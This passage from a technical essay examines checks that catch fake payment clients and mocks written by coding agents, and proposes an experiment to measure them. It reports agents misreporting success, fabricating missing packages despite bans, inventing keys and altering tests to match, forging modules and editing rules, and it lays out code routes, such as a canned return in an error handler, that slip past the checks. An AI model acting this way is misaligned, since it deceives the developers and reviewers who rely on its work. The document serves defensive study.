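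The entry should include the command and its error because an agent's summary is weak evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 69.3% of the claims it studied as overstating success. In one case, a rebuilt plugin passed its start-up test in 19 milliseconds with a mock client, so the test did not show that the plugin would start in the real program. Yang and colleagues also found agents that wrote "all tests pass" although the log contained no matching test run.

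### Who may change the rules

An agent can also clear a finding by changing the rule, the list of exemptions or the instruction file. Wynter prevented this by making the projects' rule files read-only for the agents. A team can do the same in its own sandbox, but the protection then depends on the tool. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) lists Claude Code and Cursor as able to run a team's own check before an agent executes a command, and found no enforcement in the configuration of Codex or Copilot as of June 2026. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines whether Claude Code has a built-in control for each security rule that developers write in `CLAUDE.md`. A team could check whether it has one for "Do not edit the import rules".

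Approval in the repository works whichever agent made the change. On GitHub, a file called `CODEOWNERS` assigns people to paths:

```
# .github/CODEOWNERS
/AGENTS.md         @shop/payments-leads
/CLAUDE.md         @shop/payments-leads
/.importlinter     @shop/payments-leads
/check_imports.py  @shop/payments-leads
/check_blocked.py  @shop/payments-leads
/pyproject.toml    @shop/payments-leads
/shop/startup.py   @shop/payments-leads
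/BLOCKED.md        @shop/payments-leads
/.github/          @shop/payments-leads
```

The `CODEOWNERS` file has no effect until the team turns on the setting that requires approval from these owners before a merge. The last line protects the `CODEOWNERS` file and the workflow files that run the checks. `shop/startup.py` is on the list because it contains the approved payment clients and the exemption for the sales demo. Owners can ask why the shop needs a new line there, or whether somebody has tested a client with a real key when its line is removed from `BLOCKED.md`.

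Instruction files need an owner even if no check reads them. Sharma recommends treating `AGENTS.md` as strictly as workflow files. With ContextCov, this matters because editing the text changes the checks that the tool generates from it. Sharma also suggests that an agent blocked by a badly worded rule could propose a correction. That is useful if a person decides whether to accept it, but an agent that can merge its own correction can change "payment clients must call the payment company" to "should, where possible" and continue.

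Many teams seem to pay little attention to their agent configuration files. Madatha examined 6,145 of them in public repositories and found that 58% had only one commit. Fewer than 1% declared what the agent may do, compared with 33% of workflow files. Madatha calls both findings indicative, and the second is based on 31 confirmed files. Ghimire and Damian found that 38% of instruction files had never changed after creation, and the census of popular repositories put the share at about one in five. The samples differ, and popular projects probably maintain their files better.

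Approval can also fail if the agent has the owner's powers. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so an agent that opens one under the owner's account needs a second person to approve it. But an agent that runs with an administrator's access token may be able to merge without approval. The shop should give the agent its own account, with permission only to propose changes.

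## How many agent-written mocks these rules catch

The rules catch nearly every test double that production code imports from a test folder or a mocking library, but none that consists of a fixed answer in an error handler. The share they catch overall therefore depends on how often agents take each of the five routes, which nobody seems to have counted.

### Coverage by route

The table sorts the checks into four layers. It assumes that the team has set up and tested every rule and that the agent can't edit them. The third layer includes the rule that the program's starting file must use the real client, and the fourth is mostly the start-up list of approved classes.

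| Route | Build separation | Import rules | Type and required-dependency rules | Wiring and package checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported double | Caught if the package leaves out the test folder | Caught: the import names test code | Caught if the starting file must use the real client | Caught: class not approved |
| Library mock | Caught if production lacks the library | Caught: the import names the library | Caught if the starting file must use the real client | Caught: class not approved |
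| Hand-written double | Missed: ordinary production code | Missed: no forbidden import | Caught if it is outside the adapter package or has no network code | Caught: class not approved |
| Canned response, always | Missed: real file | Missed: no forbidden import | Caught if `charge` must send a request | Missed: approved name |
| Canned response, in the error handler | Missed: real file | Missed: no forbidden import | Missed: the real call is there | Missed: approved name |
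| Configured double | Caught if the fake is in a test-support package | Caught if only the developers' starting file may import it | Caught if only the developers' starting file may use it | Caught at start-up, if the setting is wrong |

If an agent deletes a `test` scope from the build file, the overlap in the first two rows helps because three layers remain. Only one check covers a response that is always canned, and that check is reliable only in its strict form.

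Structural rules can use file paths and import graphs to catch a misplaced module or a forbidden dependency but, as Sharma notes, not a violation that depends on what the code is meant to do. In his example, an agent reads and writes another component's stored settings directly instead of defining a proper interface. A `return True` after a failed charge is a similar case, since the same line would be correct in a function that checks whether a shop is open.

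The start-up list covers four of the five routes, but it is checked only when the program starts with its production wiring. An agent may never start it that way, so a person finds the failure on the staging server and has to send the work back.

### Five versions of one change

Suppose an agent must connect the Java shop's checkout to the payment company and has no network access. It submits the change five times, using a different route each time:

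```java
// 1. imported double
new Checkout(new testsupport.FakePaymentGateway());

// 2. library mock
PaymentGateway mock = Mockito.mock(PaymentGateway.class);
Mockito.when(mock.charge(any(), anyLong())).thenReturn(true);
new Checkout(mock);

// 3. hand-written double, in shop.payments
new Checkout(new SimplePaymentGateway());

// 4. canned response: charge() only returns true
new Checkout(new HttpPaymentGateway());

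// 5. configured double, in shop.offline
new Checkout("live".equals(System.getenv("PAYMENT_MODE"))
    ? new HttpPaymentGateway() : new OfflineGateway());
```

Version 2 needs its `when` line because a Mockito mock refuses every charge by default.

Maven stops versions 1 and 2, which don't compile. The import rule would report the same two, so here it helps only if somebody has changed the build file. In the Python shop, the import rule is the first check to report version 2.

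The ArchUnit rules stop versions 3 and 5. `SimplePaymentGateway` and `OfflineGateway` are both outside the adapter package, and neither uses the network. The rules also stop version 4, but if the agent left an unused `HttpClient` in the class, only the stricter network rule catches it.

The start-up list would reject versions 1, 2 and 3 if they reached it. It rejects version 5 only on a server where `PAYMENT_MODE` is missing or wrong, and it accepts version 4 everywhere.

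With the strict rule, the team has stopped all five attempts. The agent's sixth attempt makes a correct network call but has `return true` in the `catch` block, and every layer accepts it. The rules have caught five of six attempts, or 83%, but the shop still ships a test double. Anyone reporting recall should therefore specify whether they counted attempts or finished tasks.

### Recall depends on the mix of routes

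Recall is the share of the real cases that a check catches. For agents' doubles it is a weighted sum over the routes:

```
recall = sum over routes of
         (share of doubles that take the route)
         × (chance that the rules catch that route)
```

The next table applies the formula to two mixes with invented shares. The chances are also rough. A 1 means "caught", a 0 means "missed", and 0.9 and 0.5 are guesses for routes that the rules catch only under certain conditions.

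| Route | Chance, build and import rules | Chance, all four layers | Mix A | Mix B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported double | 1 | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| Library mock | 1 | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Hand-written double | 0 | 0.9 | 15% | 30% |
| Canned response, always | 0 | 0.5 | 5% | 25% |
| Canned response, in the error handler | 0 | 0 | 5% | 25% |
| Configured double | 0 | 0.9 | 5% | 10% |

For mix B and all four layers, the sum is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.125 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.585. The four results are:

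| Rules | Recall, mix A | Recall, mix B |
|---|---|---|
| Build and import rules | 70% | 10% |
| All four layers | 90.5% | 58.5% |

The same import rules look effective in one project and nearly useless in the other. The error handler also limits recall to at most 95% in mix A and 75% in mix B, even if the other chances were all 1.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) estimated such a ceiling for a different problem, code in which a language model uses library features that don't exist. Static analysis tools found between 16% and 70% of all errors in the generated code, depending on the model and the dataset. After manually identifying errors that no static method could plausibly catch, the researchers put the upper limit between 48.5% and 77%. Recall for agents' mocks probably varies by a similar amount,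 which a single figure wouldn't show.

The team can't calculate the combined catch rate from each layer's own rate, because the layers can fail for the same reason. If the build and the import rule each caught 90% of imported doubles independently, together they would catch 99%. But in the Python shop, `pyproject.toml` contains both the list of folders to package and Ruff's ban on `unittest.mock`, so a single careless edit can disable both. To measure the combined rate, the team has to run all the layers on the same doubles and count how many get through.

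Mix B is probably closer to what agents do when they can't reach a service. The made-up journal summary and the hard-coded replies that Goedecke complains about are canned responses, and neither imports test code. There is also some evidence for mix A. Hora and Robbes found project instructions that tell agents to mock external APIs and to use `MagicMock()` for configuration objects. Those instructions concern tests, but an agent that has just followed them could easily use the same library in production code.

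### What the nearest studies measured

A search of research papers and the web found no benchmark, pull-request study or company report with a count of how many agent-written mocks these rules catch. Some large studies of agents' work cover related topics but don't report results for test doubles separately.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of them the agent had broken an explicit constraint, in 23% it had misreported its own work, and in 18% it had written faulty code. A fake payment client could fall into any of these categories. The data leave out fakes that nobody noticed, because they drew no objection.

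Pull requests are also hard to use for counting mocks. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests by agents. A third of the rejected ones showed no visible reason for the decision, and only 35.7% reflected a clear failure by the agent, so we can learn little about mocks from a count of rejections. The company CodeRabbit compared AI-assisted and human code in 470 pull requests. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, its findings concern logic, correctness, readability and security, which are categories too broad to show how many clients were fakes.

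Mocks could be common in agent-assisted commits even though Ghimire and Damian found a low rate of new import violations in them. `SimplePaymentGateway` breaks no import rule, so a project could have a fake behind every service interface and no violations.

The closest study, *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), tested agents that install a project's dependencies and run its tests. By design, each project needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a replacement or changed the tests, so every pass counted as a fabrication.

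SetupX, an agent system, running the model Qwen3.5 Plus, fabricated the missing package in all 16 runs without a rule. It still did so in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt forbade writing, stubbing or mocking a missing dependency. One agent recalled the rule but built the fake package anyway, calling it "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". In a modified version of a real project that lacked a secret key for checking signatures, SetupX searched for the key, tried to guess it, invented one, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected signature in the test to match.

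Matter tested written rules, not import rules or architecture tests, but the fakes show a gap in the coverage table. Suppose the payment company supplies a Python library, `paymentco`, that the agent can't download. The agent writes a package with that name and installs it in its sandbox. `HttpPaymentGateway` then imports the package name it should, so it passes both the import rule and a rule that payment clients must use `paymentco`. The gateway's class is also on the approved list. The fake is a canned response inside the library that the real client calls.

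A clean build works best here. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, grades each change a second time in a fresh container. Several agents that couldn't download a Go module had forged one outside their submitted change, for instance by editing the shared module cache. All the forgeries passed in the agents' sandboxes and failed in the clean container. The shop gets the same protection by installing its wheel in an empty environment on every change, as long as the installer fetches `paymentco` from the company's real source. A clean build still accepts a fake package if the agent commits it to the repository and points the build file at it.

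### Blocked imports and the next attempt

A check that blocks imports may push agents to write doubles inside the production module. This is a hypothesis, because none of the studies compares the doubles that agents write with and without an import rule.

If blocked agents switch to routes the rules miss, recall on first attempts overstates the benefit. Of 100 doubles in mix A, the build and import rules stop 70. If half of the blocked agents switch to a canned response that the rules miss, 35 more doubles ship along with the 30 the rules never caught. The rules have a recall of 70% but reduce the number of shipped doubles by only 35%. In general, the reduction is the recall multiplied by the share of blocked agents that don't switch to a route the rules miss.

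Some evidence fits the hypothesis. The agents in Wynter's study sometimes cleared a finding by deleting the feature, and the forged Go modules came from agents that could not download the real ones. In both cases, the agents worked around an obstacle.

An obstacle can also lead to an honest report. Matter built a simpler agent to test this, with two impossible projects and eight runs on each. Some versions had a tool for reporting a problem, which is close to the `BLOCKED.md` file suggested for the shop:

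| What the agent received | Fabricated, Qwen3.5-Plus | Fabricated, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rule and no reporting tool | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Reporting tool only | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Tool and a general policy against cheating | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| The same, with a ban on stand-ins for missing dependencies | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Tool and a direct ban in the prompt; the run ends once the agent reports | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

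The reporting tool alone did not reduce fabrication. Adding a general policy reduced it for GPT-5.6 Luna, but Qwen3.5-Plus fabricated in every run until a rule specified the forbidden behaviour. An import rule's error message could supply both the ban and the way to report, since the agent reads it when it is blocked. The result may not apply to every coding tool. In Repo2Run, another system for installing projects, the agent still fabricated in all 16 runs after Matter added the ban and the reporting option to the existing interface. The fabrication stopped only when the agent could report through a proper tool call and had a new prompt that put less weight on passing tests.

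### The case for rules that miss some doubles

Even at 10% recall, the import rule is worth having because it takes only a few lines of configuration and runs in seconds. *On the Benefit of Automated Static Analysis* (2016), a study of small and medium-sized software companies, reports that analyzing a system's architecture took less than ten seconds. The rule also produces the same result every time it runs on the same code, whereas a language model reviewing the code may not.

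It also raises few false alarms. Rules that match names raise more. The lint rule `no-mock-data-in-prod`, described in Deslint's *AI-coding hygiene*, reports fixed data in variables with names such as `mockUsers` or `fakeData`, and placeholder addresses such as `user@example.com` anywhere in production source. It would catch some canned data that import rules miss, but it would also report a sign-up form that shows the address as a hint, and it would miss a hard-coded `return True`.

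The rules also shorten the reviewer's work. In a shop with 300 source files, a fake payment client could be anywhere. Once all four layers pass, any remaining fake is most likely in the body of an approved client, and the shop has only one, `http_gateway.py`. A person can read that file in five minutes and check what each `except` block returns. This may be the best reason to write the location rule, even for a team that doubts its recall.

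Static rules can only check dependencies that are visible in the code. The 2016 study had to leave out one system because its parts were connected dynamically and the tool found almost no dependencies between them. If the shop loaded every component by a name from its settings, the import and dependency layers would have little to examine, and the start-up list would have to catch most of the mocks. Many teams have no rules. In a survey of 395 developers that Ghimire and Damian cite, teams seldom checked their code against its intended architecture, and automated checks were even rarer.

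### An experiment to measure recall

An experiment could replace the invented shares with measured ones. It would need a few dozen small programs, each with an interface to a service, such as payments, mail or maps, but no real client. Each repository would include the service's documentation, so that an agent could write a correct client without connecting to the service. Some tasks should be repairs or configuration changes, because over 65% of the incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed arose in those kinds of work.

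The researchers would vary two things:

- *The service.* In half the runs the agent has no network access and no key. In the other half it can call a stand-in server that follows the documentation. Any doubles in these runs have another cause than a missing service.
- *The rules.* A third of the agents work without checks, a third with build separation and import rules, and a third with all four layers. The agents in the last two groups see the error messages and can try again.

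The agents must not be able to edit the checks or the stand-in server. *BackendForge* (2026) similarly lets the agent that builds its reference services repair the implementation but not the specification or the accepted tests.

The programs should also look like ordinary projects. Matter made the test repositories more realistic after an agent remarked that one appeared to be only a test setup.

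The researchers shouldn't rely on the agent's closing message to find the doubles. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 37% of 435 work reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Nor can they use the rules themselves, since recall measured that way would always be 100%. They can instead build each submitted change in a clean container and run it against a server that logs every request:

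| Probe | Expected of a correct client | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid card, server running | One charge in the log, order paid | Any double that sends no request |
| Card that the server refuses | Order declined | A client that ignores the reply |
| Server switched off | Order held, or an error | A fixed answer in the error handler |
| Payment setting missing | Program refuses to start, or uses the real client | A configured double |

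Before any agent ran, Wynter tested each defect detector on code with and without the planted defect. The probes need the same test on a known good client and a known double. Two people would then read each change that failed a probe and either assign it to a route or mark it as an ordinary bug. A double in the `tests` folder doesn't count, and neither does a real client that has never reached the service.

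To calculate recall, the researchers would run all the rules on the doubles from the group that worked without checks, since no rule had influenced those doubles. That gives the share of each route and the chance of catching it. Estimating a recall near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 doubles. If 30% of the runs without a service ended in a double, that group alone would need about 1,300 runs, and more if several runs share a task, because runs on the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Even zero fabrications in 16 runs, as in the best condition above, is compatible with a true rate of about 17%.

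Clean controls, which contain only legitimate code, show how often the rules raise false alarms. The correct clients from the runs with a working server can serve as controls. The researchers should add some awkward but legitimate changes, such as a `RetryingPaymentGateway`, an `InMemoryPriceCache` and a checkout that holds orders during an outage.

Researchers could use the groups that saw the error messages to test the displacement hypothesis, which predicts more hand-written doubles and canned responses per 100 runs. They would need to compare those counts, not proportions. An import rule that works removes imported doubles, so hand-written doubles and canned responses become a larger share of what is left even if no agent changes its behaviour.
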